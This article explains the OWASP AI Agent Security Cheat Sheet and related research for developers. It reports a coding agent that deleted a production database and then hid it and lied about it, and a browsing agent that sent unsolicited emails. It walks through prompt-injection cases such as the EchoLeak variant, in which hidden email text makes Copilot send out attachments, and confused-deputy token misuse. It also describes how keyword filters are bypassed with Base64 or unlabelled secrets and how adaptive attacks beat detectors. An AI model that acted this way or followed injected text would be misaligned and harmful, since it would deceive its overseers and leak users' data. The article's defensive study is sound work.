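# The OWASP AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet

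## What the cheat sheet is and how it fits with OWASP's lists of AI risks

The *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* is a short guide for developers who build software agents on large language models. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that issues free guidance on software security, publishes it as part of its Cheat Sheet Series, in which each short document covers one security topic. It lists the main ways an agent can fail or come under an attacker's control and recommends practices for preventing them, most with sample Python code. The cheat sheet is easiest to understand alongside OWASP's longer works on AI risk, which include two ranked lists and a catalogue of threats.

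### How an agent works and how text can hijack it

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often over many steps. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as searching a mailbox or running a database query. OWASP's threat catalogue, *Agentic AI* (2025), lists planning, memory and tool use as an agent's typical capabilities. Memory can hold the steps of the current session or persist from one session to the next.

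An agent runs in a loop. The developer's software first assembles a block of text, the context, from standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and anything relevant from memory. The model reads the context and produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request giving a tool's name and parameters. The software, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the updated context and chooses the next step. Most of the cheat sheet's defenses apply either where text enters the context or memory, or where the software decides whether to run a call.

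The weakness is that the model receives the developer's instructions and the body of a stranger's email in a single stream of text, with no reliable way to tell which parts to follow and which to treat as data. Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers largely solved it with the parameterized query, which sends the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, another security company, that language models have no equivalent, "so every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of language model risks, said in the same article that three years earlier the community had thought careful programming could mostly prevent this kind of attack on language models too,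 but that this had proved false.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it is in content that the agent reads. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails someone in a company, with instructions hidden in the thread, and the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise it. The hidden instructions are to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments, so the agent goes from summarising the messages to sending them outside the company. The victim doesn't click on anything. The agent uses the victim's own permissions throughout, so a check on access rights alone would not block any step.

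### The form of the sheet

Volunteers maintain the Cheat Sheet Series in a public repository on GitHub. Anyone can open an issue or submit a change, and a core team acknowledges the issues it wants someone to work on. The agent sheet was in the repository by 3 March 2026, since contributors were proposing changes to it by then.

The *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, as it stood on 30 June 2026, opens with twelve "key risks", but two of them describe the same risk, malicious configuration of AI developer consoles, in different words. The list mixes attacks with their consequences. The attacks include prompt injection and memory poisoning (planting false or malicious content in an agent's stored memory), and the consequences include data exfiltration and "denial of wallet", in which an agent stuck in a loop runs up large bills. One incident can therefore fall under several headings. For example,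 the EchoLeak variant is a prompt injection, a hijacking of the agent's goal and a data leak.

The body of the sheet covers eight practice areas: tool security and least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task needs), input validation, memory, human approval, output validation, monitoring, communication between agents, and data protection. Each area has four or five one-line recommendations, and all but input validation have Python samples. For input validation, the sheet refers readers to a separate OWASP cheat sheet on prompt injection.

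The samples are more sketches than finished components, and several call functions that the sheet doesn't define. For example, the memory sample passes each new entry through a function for sanitizing injection attempts, but includes no code for recognising them. A developer who copies the sample still has to write that code, which is the hardest part.

The sheet ends with eight dos and eight don'ts. They mostly repeat the recommendations but occasionally add something. For example, sandboxing (running code in an isolated environment where it can do little damage) appears by name only in the don'ts.

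### The three companion documents

A different group within OWASP, the GenAI Security Project, writes the longer documents. OWASP first published *Agentic AI*, its Threats and Mitigations guide, in February 2025 and revised it that December. The guide provides a threat model, a structured account of what can go wrong in a system and how its builders can respond. It describes seventeen threats, numbered T1 to T17, with countermeasures for each. Readers answer six questions about their system's design to find the threats that apply to it. For example, a team can skip memory poisoning if its agent stores no memory, and threats to messages between agents if it has only one agent.

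The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, or Agentic Top 10, is a shorter list of risks specific to agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 after more than a year of work by over 100 contributors. The board that reviewed it included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) explains that the project had already written about models with too much freedom to act, but wanted to cover agent security in more depth. Most entries include known incidents. The entry on memory poisoning, for example, includes an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini.

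The oldest of the three is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, or LLM Top 10, which ranks risks in any application built on a language model. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this edition is the first to draw an explicit boundary between the LLM list, which covers the model as a component inside an application, and the Agentic Top 10, which covers the model as an actor with tools and memory. The lists still overlap, because one of the LLM list's highest entries, excessive agency, is about what happens when a model has tools.

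A developer who has read all three will know which risks to worry about and in what order, but may still not know what code to write. The cheat sheet is for that developer. It contains no rankings, incident descriptions, or measurements of how well its recommendations work.

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that the GenAI Security Project had also received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to extend the project's guidance toward enforcing controls while an agent runs.

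### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

Earlier editions of the LLM Top 10 were based only on practitioners' judgment. Wilson told ReversingLabs that for the 2026 edition the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, to sort them. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders reasoned that a single noisy year of data should not overturn the view of hundreds of practitioners, though a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differ widely.

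Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. OWASP uses the term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Only unbounded consumption, the runaway use of computing resources, rose further, from tenth to sixth. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a member of the Agentic Top 10's review board, said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgment matches the incident record especially clearly on excessive agency. This gives some support to the cheat sheet's emphasis on narrow tools and human approval.

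Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system can repair its own security gaps only if it is free to act on them, so restricting it for safety leaves it less secure. This objection is somewhat persuasive for agents whose job is repair, but it doesn't justify letting an agent that summarises email send attachments to strangers.

Prompt injection kept first place on the list, although it would have dropped off if ranked by incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count understates the danger.

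We can't test that explanation with these counts. Strong defenses would lead to few public reports, but so would a shortage of attacks, or attacks that victims never noticed or reported. The databases include only published incidents, not the total number of attempts. Without that total, or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended systems, we can't tell these possibilities apart. The way incidents are classified may also hide some cases. If hidden text in an email makes an agent delete files, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under excessive agency, and it would not be counted as an injection.

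Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that defenses let few attacks through. The two claims could both be true if the defenses that work are mostly outside the model, in limits on what it can reach. The 2026 edition's main advice, as Invicti quotes it, is that developers should assume someone will fool the model and build the system around it so that nothing important breaks.

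### What the sheet covers, and where it is thin

The table below matches the cheat sheet's eight practice areas to entries in the other three documents. The cheat sheet does not refer to these numbered entries, so the placement of each practice area and every match to the Agentic Top 10 are editorial judgments. A dagger means that OWASP's Threats and Mitigations guide itself names the LLM risk in that row when it describes the threat. The guide uses the 2025 numbering, which the table converts to the 2026 numbering. OWASP has also mapped the Agentic Top 10 to the other lists, and its pairings may differ from these.

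| Practice area in the cheat sheet | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 | Threats and Mitigations guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool security and least privilege | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse; ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse (in part) | T2 Tool Misuse†; T3 Privilege Compromise†; T11 Unexpected Code Attacks |
| 2. Input validation and injection defense | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | T6 Goal Manipulation† |
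| 3. Memory and context security | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning; LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | T1 Memory Poisoning† |
| 4. Human-in-the-loop controls | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (in part) | T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors (in part); T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop (in part) |
| 5. Output validation and guardrails | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM10 Improper Output Handling | ASI02 Tool Misuse; ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | T2 Tool Misuse; T11 Unexpected Code Attacks† |
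| 6. Monitoring and observability | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | ASI10 Rogue Agents (in part) | T4 Resource Overload†; T8 Repudiation and Untraceability |
| 7. Multi-agent security | LLM03 Excessive Agency; LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; ASI08 Cascading Failures | T12 Communication Poisoning†; T13 Rogue Agents†; T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems; T16 Protocol Abuse |
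| 8. Data protection and privacy | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | No close match | No close match |

The table omits supply chain risk (LLM04, ASI04 and T17), although the cheat sheet names it as a key risk. An agent's supply chain consists of the models, tools, prompts and libraries that its developers take from elsewhere. In OWASP's example, an attacker placed a destructive prompt in the source repository of Amazon's coding agent Q, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it in an update that reached thousands of developers. The prompt failed to run as intended. The Threats and Mitigations guide recommends digital signatures on components, inventories of what an agent contains, and peer review of changes to prompts. The cheat sheet recommends nothing equivalent, though narrow permissions would limit what a bad component could do.

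The cheat sheet also omits misinformation (LLM07). This is awkward because, according to Invicti, practitioners underrate this risk more than any other, voting it near the bottom although it ranked near the top in the incident record. The sheet's output checks cover forbidden tools, leaked secrets and excessive traffic, but not whether what the model has written is true.

The sheet covers only half of the identity problem (ASI03). It recommends limiting what each tool can do, but gives no method for establishing on whose authority an agent is acting. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub access token. The token leaks to a second, less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker then asks the second agent to make a private repository public. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses powers that the person instructing it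 does not have. A list of permitted tools would not stop the attack, because the tool is on the list. The downstream system has to check whether the user is allowed to take that action, and OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends authorizing actions there instead of relying on the model to decide.

People's misplaced trust in agents (ASI09) weakens the sheet's approval step. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an assistant reports that a payment to a supplier is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has corrupted that verification, and a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment. The sheet recommends this kind of human approval, and the preview in its approval sample includes an explanation that comes with the agent's request. But the sheet has no advice on how a reviewer should check such an explanation.

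Agents can also do harm without an attacker, which OWASP covers under rogue agents (ASI10) and T7. The usual example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database. Sotiropoulos quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent then "hid it and lied about it". Least privilege and human approval help whatever the cause of the behavior, and a log of tool calls lets investigators check what the agent did without relying on its own account. The cheat sheet includes no measure specifically against agents giving false reports.

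### Proposed revisions

Contributors have tried to fill some of these gaps. In March 2026 the GitHub user lidiiafedynchuk proposed two new sections in *AI_Agent_Security_Cheat_Sheet*. The first would cover high-impact actions, such as deleting data or changing access rights. Its main idea is to separate decision from execution. One agent issues a short-lived signed authorization, and a separate component checks its scope, expiry date and privilege level before acting. This would stop stale or overly broad requests. It would not necessarily stop a hijacked agent from signing a harmful request within its scope, so the proposal also calls for extra checks on high-risk actions, such as explicit user confirmation or manual review.

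The second section would cover testing before release. Developers would simulate prompt injection, memory poisoning, runaway loops and attempts to bypass approval, and run the tests automatically whenever the software changes. lidiiafedynchuk called this section "very critical". The current sheet gives developers no procedure for checking whether their defenses work. The core team marked the proposal as acknowledged, which allowed someone to start writing the text.

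Another contributor submitted a finished section on identity, which would have covered the half of ASI03 that the cheat sheet leaves out. The section would have required agents to pass the user's own login token to every backend tool, so that the backend could check that user's permissions and the agent could never act as a "super-user". The submission was closed in May 2026 without being merged. On 30 June, the *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* still had its eight original practice areas and no section on identity, high-impact actions or testing.

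## Restricting tools and checking each tool call

An agent's software can stop a harmful action after the model proposes it but before it runs. Two of the sheet's practice areas, tool security and output validation, consist mostly of checks at this point.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a quarterly report. The model produces a tool call, which is text that names `read_file` and gives the path `/app/reports/q3.pdf`. Before running it, the software checks, in order, that the text has the expected structure (schema validation), that the tool is on the list this agent may use, and that the path is in a folder the tool may open. If the action is risky, the software also waits for human approval. The tool then opens the file under an account on the computer, and the operating system applies that account's permissions. The file's contents go back into the model's context, and a final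 filter can inspect whatever the agent writes or sends as a result.

The list of tools, the permitted folders and the account's permissions still limit what the agent can do after a successful injection changes what the model proposes, as long as ordinary code enforces these limits and the agent can't edit them.

### Narrow tools

The sheet recommends applying least privilege by giving an agent few tools and limiting the scope of each, such as to read-only access to particular resources. It also recommends separate sets of tools for different levels of trust. For example, a company's internal assistant might be able to query the customer database while its public chatbot can only search the product catalog. A stranger who hijacks the chatbot then has no tool that can reach customer records.

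The *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* contrasts a bad tool configuration with a good one. The bad one is a tool that runs any shell command. A shell is the text interface to an operating system, so the tool can read files, delete them, install programs and upload data. The good one is a read-only file tool with an allowlist of one folder, `/app/reports/`. A developer would have to foresee every harmful command to make the shell tool safe, but only has to know where the reports are to restrict the file reader.

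The file reader also blocks file names that match certain patterns, including `*.key` and `*secret*`. This check is weaker, since it would block a report called `secretary-travel.pdf` but allow a file called `credentials.json`.

However, both configurations are only data. A list of allowed paths has no effect until code reads it and refuses other paths. The sheet presents the samples as tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) lists six fields for a tool: a name, a title, a description, an input schema, an output schema and annotations. It does not list the sheet's `allowed_paths`, `allowed_operations` or `blocked_patterns`. A developer who copies the "good" sample and writes no further code could end up with a file reader that opens any file its account can open.

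The check therefore has to go inside the tool, and it is easy to get wrong. The path `/app/reports/../../etc/passwd` starts with the right folder, but each `..` moves up one level, so the path leads to a system file. The code must work out the real location before comparing it with the allowlist. Running the tool under an account that can read only the reports folder helps protect other files if the check has a bug.

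MCP's tool annotations are only hints, so they can't replace such checks. The charter of the Model Context Protocol group that works on them lists four, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. The standard tells clients not to trust these hints unless they trust the server, since a malicious server could label a deletion tool as read-only. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog suggests using the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, a client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically but ask before running a destructive one. The post also discusses proposals for richer labels, which would let a client detect when one session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

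Removing unused tools matters more under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) than in a conventional program because, according to MCP's draft specification, the model can discover and call tools automatically. OWASP gives the example of a plugin that developers tried, replaced with a better one and forgot to remove. A hijacked agent can still use that plugin, even though no one intends it to.

### The email summarizer

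OWASP's main example of excessive agency is an assistant that summarizes a user's incoming mail. Its developer chose a ready-made mail plugin that can also send messages. As in the EchoLeak variant, an attacker hides instructions in an email. In this case, the instructions are to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP identifies three causes of excessive agency and gives a separate fix for each in this example.

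The first cause is excessive functionality, which means the tool can do things the task doesn't require. If the developer switches to a plugin that only reads mail, the hijacked model may still output a call to send a message, but the call fails because the plugin has no function for sending. The attacker can still distort the summary, for instance with a false warning that contains a link, because the model reads the attacker's text.

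The second is excessive permissions. If the plugin logs in with an administrator's account that covers every mailbox in the company, the hijacked assistant could search everyone's mail. If the plugin logs in as the user, the damage is limited to one mailbox, but the attack still works because the user is allowed to send mail. OWASP therefore recommends a read-only login through OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an application limited access. The mail server will then reject any attempt to send mail, even if the plugin still has a send function.

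The third is excessive autonomy, where the agent takes high-impact actions without anyone's approval. Requiring the user to review each draft and press "send" keeps the stolen information from leaving the mailbox, but only if the user notices the strange recipient. This is the only one of the three fixes that still lets the assistant help with replies.

OWASP also mentions limiting how many messages the assistant can send, but only as a way to reduce the damage, since one message is enough to leak a password.

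The hijacked assistant is another confused deputy, since it can open a mailbox that the attacker can't. Running tools with the user's permissions solves this problem when the person instructing the agent lacks the necessary rights, as with the leaked GitHub token. It doesn't stop the email attack, because the logged-in user is allowed to send mail, even though someone else wrote the instruction. To stop that attack, the software has to track where an instruction came from, or at least identify which actions the user's request calls for.

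Narrow permissions also limit the damage from mistakes that no attacker caused. OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damage from a model malfunction whatever its cause, including hallucination. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. If its login had given it read-only access to production data, the same command would have returned an error. Coding agents sometimes need to delete tables, so a sensible arrangement is to give them full rights on a test copy and read-only rights on the live database.

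Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, cite a web-browsing agent that encountered a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

### Testing the output checks

The sheet's output sample puts several checks between the model and the tools. The version of 30 June 2026 won't run as printed, because it uses Python's `json` and `re` modules without importing them. The imports are easy to add, but tracing a few inputs through the code reveals more serious problems.

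The first check requires each call to have a tool name and a dictionary of parameters, and it checks the name against an allowlist of four (`search`, `read_file`, `calculator` and `get_weather`). If a hijacked model proposes a call to `send_email`, it gets an error. But the schema accepts any parameters, so a call to `read_file` passes even if the path is `/etc/passwd` or `/app/.env`, the kind of file where developers often keep passwords. A stricter schema would define the permitted parameters for each tool.

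The second check rejects parameters containing words such as "password", "secret" or "token". This blocks harmless searches, such as "how many tokens fit on a page" or one for the company secretary's phone number. The check also misses most actual secrets because it matches labels rather than the secret values themselves. An agent can get past it by sending an API key without the words "API key", or by first converting the text to Base64, a common encoding that turns "password" into `cGFzc3dvcmQ=`.

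Another function looks for data exfiltration. One of its rules flags output that contains "http" and any of the words "base64", "encode" or "password". The rule would flag an answer that links to a tutorial on how to encode text, but it would miss a web address containing encoded data unless one of those words also appeared.

The other rule is meant to catch large uploads, defined as calls to `http_request` or `webhook` with more than 10,000 characters of parameters. It can never work on the output the sample expects, which has this form:

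```
{"response": "...",
 "tool_calls": [{"tool_name": "webhook", "parameters": {...}}]}
```

The rule looks for a top-level `tool_name`, which doesn't exist because the calls are inside the `tool_calls` list. A developer could fix this by checking each call in the list. Even then the rule would never apply, because neither tool is among the four allowed names and the first check would already have rejected the call. If a developer also added the tools to the allowlist, the rule would catch bulk uploads but not a 40-character key.

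The rate limiter has a similar flaw. It allows 100 outputs a minute but counts each output once, no matter how many tool calls it contains.

Better patterns would help only up to a point. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. In the attacks, a hidden instruction told the agent to include a file of secrets in the upload. When a sandbox cut off the network entirely, no attack succeeded, but in the larger of two experiments only 12 of 24 harmless runs succeeded. When a separate program delivered requests to approved addresses, legitimate uploads worked again, but the agent could also leak the secrets because the program checked where each request was going but not what it contained.

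The researchers then added a filter that refused any upload containing a complete line from a sensitive file. All the harmless tasks still worked, but two attacks got through by sending a secret's value without the label in front of it. In a very small follow-up, the researchers allowed only the exact text approved for publication. This stopped both attacks but rejected two legitimate reports with slightly different formatting. Both reports were accepted once the comparison ignored such differences. The experiments used one model and a handful of tasks, so the rates may not carry over to other agents. But the cheat sheet's keyword filter has the same weakness and is easier to evade than the one in the study. When the permitted content is predictable, specifying it is safer than listing what to block.

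### Stricter enforcement outside the model

Several research groups have built stronger versions of these checks and measured how much less useful they make the agent. Most of the groups use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack, in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits the agent into two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. For the email summarizer, the program would fetch the new messages, pass them to the second model and display its summary. The hostile email can affect the summary but can't add a step that sends mail, because the planning model never reads it. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, so a developer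 can add rules, such as one that blocks sending private data to unapproved recipients. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains and tests the design.

Singh and Srinivasa cite the original figures, in which CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner must write its program before seeing any data, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance.

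To measure security, the same researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. CaMeL cut the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks that still succeeded all exploited messages between agents. One agent copied text from a website into its instructions to another, and the second agent's planner treated that text as coming from the user. Sending such text through a separate channel stopped these attacks too, but lowered the score on AssetOpsBench by about another three points.

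Progent keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks each tool call against a list of rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. At first the rules allow only a search for Alice's email. Once the agent has read the list, a language model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack, and later narrows the Slack rule to the user's own account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

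The injection could also lead the language model that writes the rules to propose one allowing the email. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether each change gives the agent more freedom. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect automatically, and the rest need approval. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so reviewing them would have taken a person little work. Singh and Srinivasa report that Progent reduced the share of tasks completed when there is no attack from 79.4% to 76.3%.

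That loss of usefulness grows steeply when the user's request is vague. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Progent using attacks that adapt to the defense. Progent did well on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent, and usefulness fell by at most 7 points on any model. But on three sets of more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini's task success rate fell from 65% to 15% for GitHub, from 35% to 0% for shopping, and from 40% to 5% for everyday errands. In many such tasks, the right action depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, as in "follow the instructions in John's email". Rules derived from the request can't separate the instructions the user would want followed from the rest, so they tend either to block useful work or to let attacks through.

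Sapien, a 2026 system from Google, bases its rules for tool calls on what the agent has already done. Tiffany and colleagues, who designed it, give the example request "refund the person who sent me money last week". To allow this, an allowlist of tool names would have to include `send_money`, and a hijacked agent could then send any amount to anyone. Sapien's rules let the agent send money only after it has read the transaction history, and only to a sender and in an amount listed there.

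The Sapien study also gives a rare estimate of how many attacks a plain allowlist can block. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the rules would permit any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, allowlists of tool names ruled out 83–87% of attacks, and Sapien ruled out 93–95%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and more than 600 tools, allowlists ruled out only 32%, and Sapien 65%. The researchers had designed the Toolathlon attacks to use tools that the task needed, and an allowlist of names gives no protection against misuse of those tools.

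These allowlists were also tighter than the cheat sheet's, because a model wrote a new one for each request. A developer who follows the sheet writes one list for everything the agent might do. For an agent with a single job, such as summarizing reports, the two kinds of list are nearly the same. For a general assistant, a fixed list has to include almost every tool, so it rules out much less.

Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent, depending on the model. Some failures came from rules that were too literal, such as one that required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". It was also slower, averaging 66–144 seconds per task, compared with 12–62 seconds for the unrestricted agent. Most of the attacks it failed to rule out put harmful content, such as a false statement in a report, into an action that the user had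 requested, which rules about tools and recipients can't reliably catch.

All three systems work best when tools are narrow. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose only tool was a shell, and adapted the ideas behind Progent and CaMeL to check each command. Neither adaptation measurably reduced the success of attacks on any of the five models. With GPT-4o-mini, the Progent version cut the share of tasks completed from 54% to 17%, while attack success fell only from 46.5% to 43%. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, and a better one might do more. Still, the result supports the sheet's preference for a file reader over a shell. A rule about who may receive an email is easy to write when sending email is a separate tool, but a shell command can send data out in too many ways to list.

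## Handling untrusted input and protecting memory

The cheat sheet's input defenses are meant to stop outside text from hijacking the agent, while its limits on tools reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do. Its memory defenses apply when the agent saves some of that text for later sessions. The input and memory defenses both depend largely on telling harmful text from harmless text, which no one can yet do reliably.

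### The five input defenses

The *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* covers each input defense in one line. It advises developers to treat all outside content as untrusted, sanitize it, use delimiters to separate it from instructions, filter known attack phrases, and consider having a separate model call validate or summarize the content. For code and details, it refers readers to OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* (the "prevention sheet" below).

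Treating content as untrusted determines which text has to go through the other checks, but blocks nothing by itself. The agent sheet's list of untrusted content includes user messages, retrieved documents, emails and responses from other software. The prevention sheet's sample pipeline checks only the message the user types. If a user asks for a summary of today's mail, the pipeline checks that request but not the mail. An agent's developer would have to run the same checks on every tool result, because indirect injections arrive there.

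Sanitizing means altering the text before the model reads it. The prevention sheet's sample collapses spaces and line breaks, reduces any character repeated four or more times in a row to a single character, replaces four known attack phrases with "[FILTERED]" and cuts the text off after 10,000 characters. The rule for repeated characters can also damage harmless text. It turns "10000" into "10", so an agent that reads invoices could get an amount wrong. Sanitizing is safer when ordinary code can recognize exactly what to remove, such as invisible characters.

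The phrase filter rejects any text that matches one of the four patterns. It also looks for scrambled spellings of six words, because language models can read words whose middle letters are jumbled. But this check also matches the correct spellings, so the filter rejects any message containing "system" or "delete", including a request to delete a duplicate calendar entry. It would still miss six of the prevention sheet's fourteen test attacks, including one in Base64 and one with spaces between the letters. It would also miss a plainly worded request to reply with the earlier attachments, as in the EchoLeak variant.

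The *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* acknowledges this weakness, warning that attackers can defeat content filters by trying enough variations. It cites research by Hughes and colleagues in which repeated attempts broke through GPT-4o's safeguards 89% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 78% of the time. Both models are old, but the filter in the sample is simpler than the safeguards they had.

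Delimiters show the model where outside text begins. The sample prompt puts the developer's part under the label `SYSTEM_INSTRUCTIONS` and the outside text under `USER_DATA_TO_PROCESS`, and adds that everything under the second label is data. This can help a model that would otherwise confuse instructions with data. Unlike a parameterized database query, though, a delimiter works only if the model treats the text under it as data.

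A separate model call can check a text for injections and report only the result, or it can summarize the text so that the main model never reads the original. The summary may still repeat an injected instruction. Removing the summarizer's tools stops it from acting on the instruction, but the main model reads the summary and still has tools. CaMeL avoids this problem by keeping the summary away from the model that plans the tool calls. When the task allows it, a simpler option is to accept only fixed fields from the summarizer, such as a date and an amount. An instruction won't fit in a date field, though the date may still be false.

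### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Published defenses of these kinds often look strong because their designers test them on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* against attackers who could adapt to each defense. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The researchers tested twelve defenses with four versions of an attack loop. In each round, the attacker proposed several texts, scored them by how well they worked against the defended system, and revised the best ones. Software ran three of the versions. One used gradients (mathematical information from inside the model), another used reinforcement learning, and the third used an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the texts. The fourth version was an online competition with more than 500 participants.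 The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original tests of most defenses had found rates near zero.

Two of the defenses closely resemble the cheat sheet's advice on delimiters. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the evolutionary search raised them to over 95% for both defenses. The prevention sheet cites StruQ as the foundation for its structured prompts. StruQ goes further than the sample by also training the model on examples of attacks, but Nasr and colleagues broke it in every case they tested.

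Detectors did little better. Attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time, and past the other, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many real notes. Another defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a request only to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON flags the results as containing an injection. Attacks beat it 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

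These figures apply to a determined attacker with generous resources. The search received each detector's confidence score as feedback, and the researchers didn't set out to measure how much effort each bypass took. An attacker who emails a company gets no such feedback, but can practice on a freely available detector. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors "useful—but limited", since detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. A developer can reasonably add one to an agent, but shouldn't give the agent wider permissions because of it.

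### Injection rates for 2026 models

Models now resist most injections in their makers' tests. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. With 200 attempts at each scenario, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

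OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model was 99.99% robust against direct injection but only 97.13% robust against indirect injection, which matters more for an agent that reads other people's text. If 2.87% of attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9713ⁿ, or about 64% for 35 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one text will often resist similar ones. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker needs only one to work.

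A low attack success rate may also mean that the test was too easy. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which no attack on Anthropic's coding agent succeeded. An independent researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. All these figures come from different tasks and attackers, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they suggest that a developer should plan for an occasional successful attack even with a very good model.

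### How the sample memory works

If an agent has no memory, an injection usually stops affecting it when the session ends and the software discards the context. If the agent saves the attacker's text to memory, the injection can affect later sessions too. The sheet's sample code for preventing this is a Python class called `SecureAgentMemory`.

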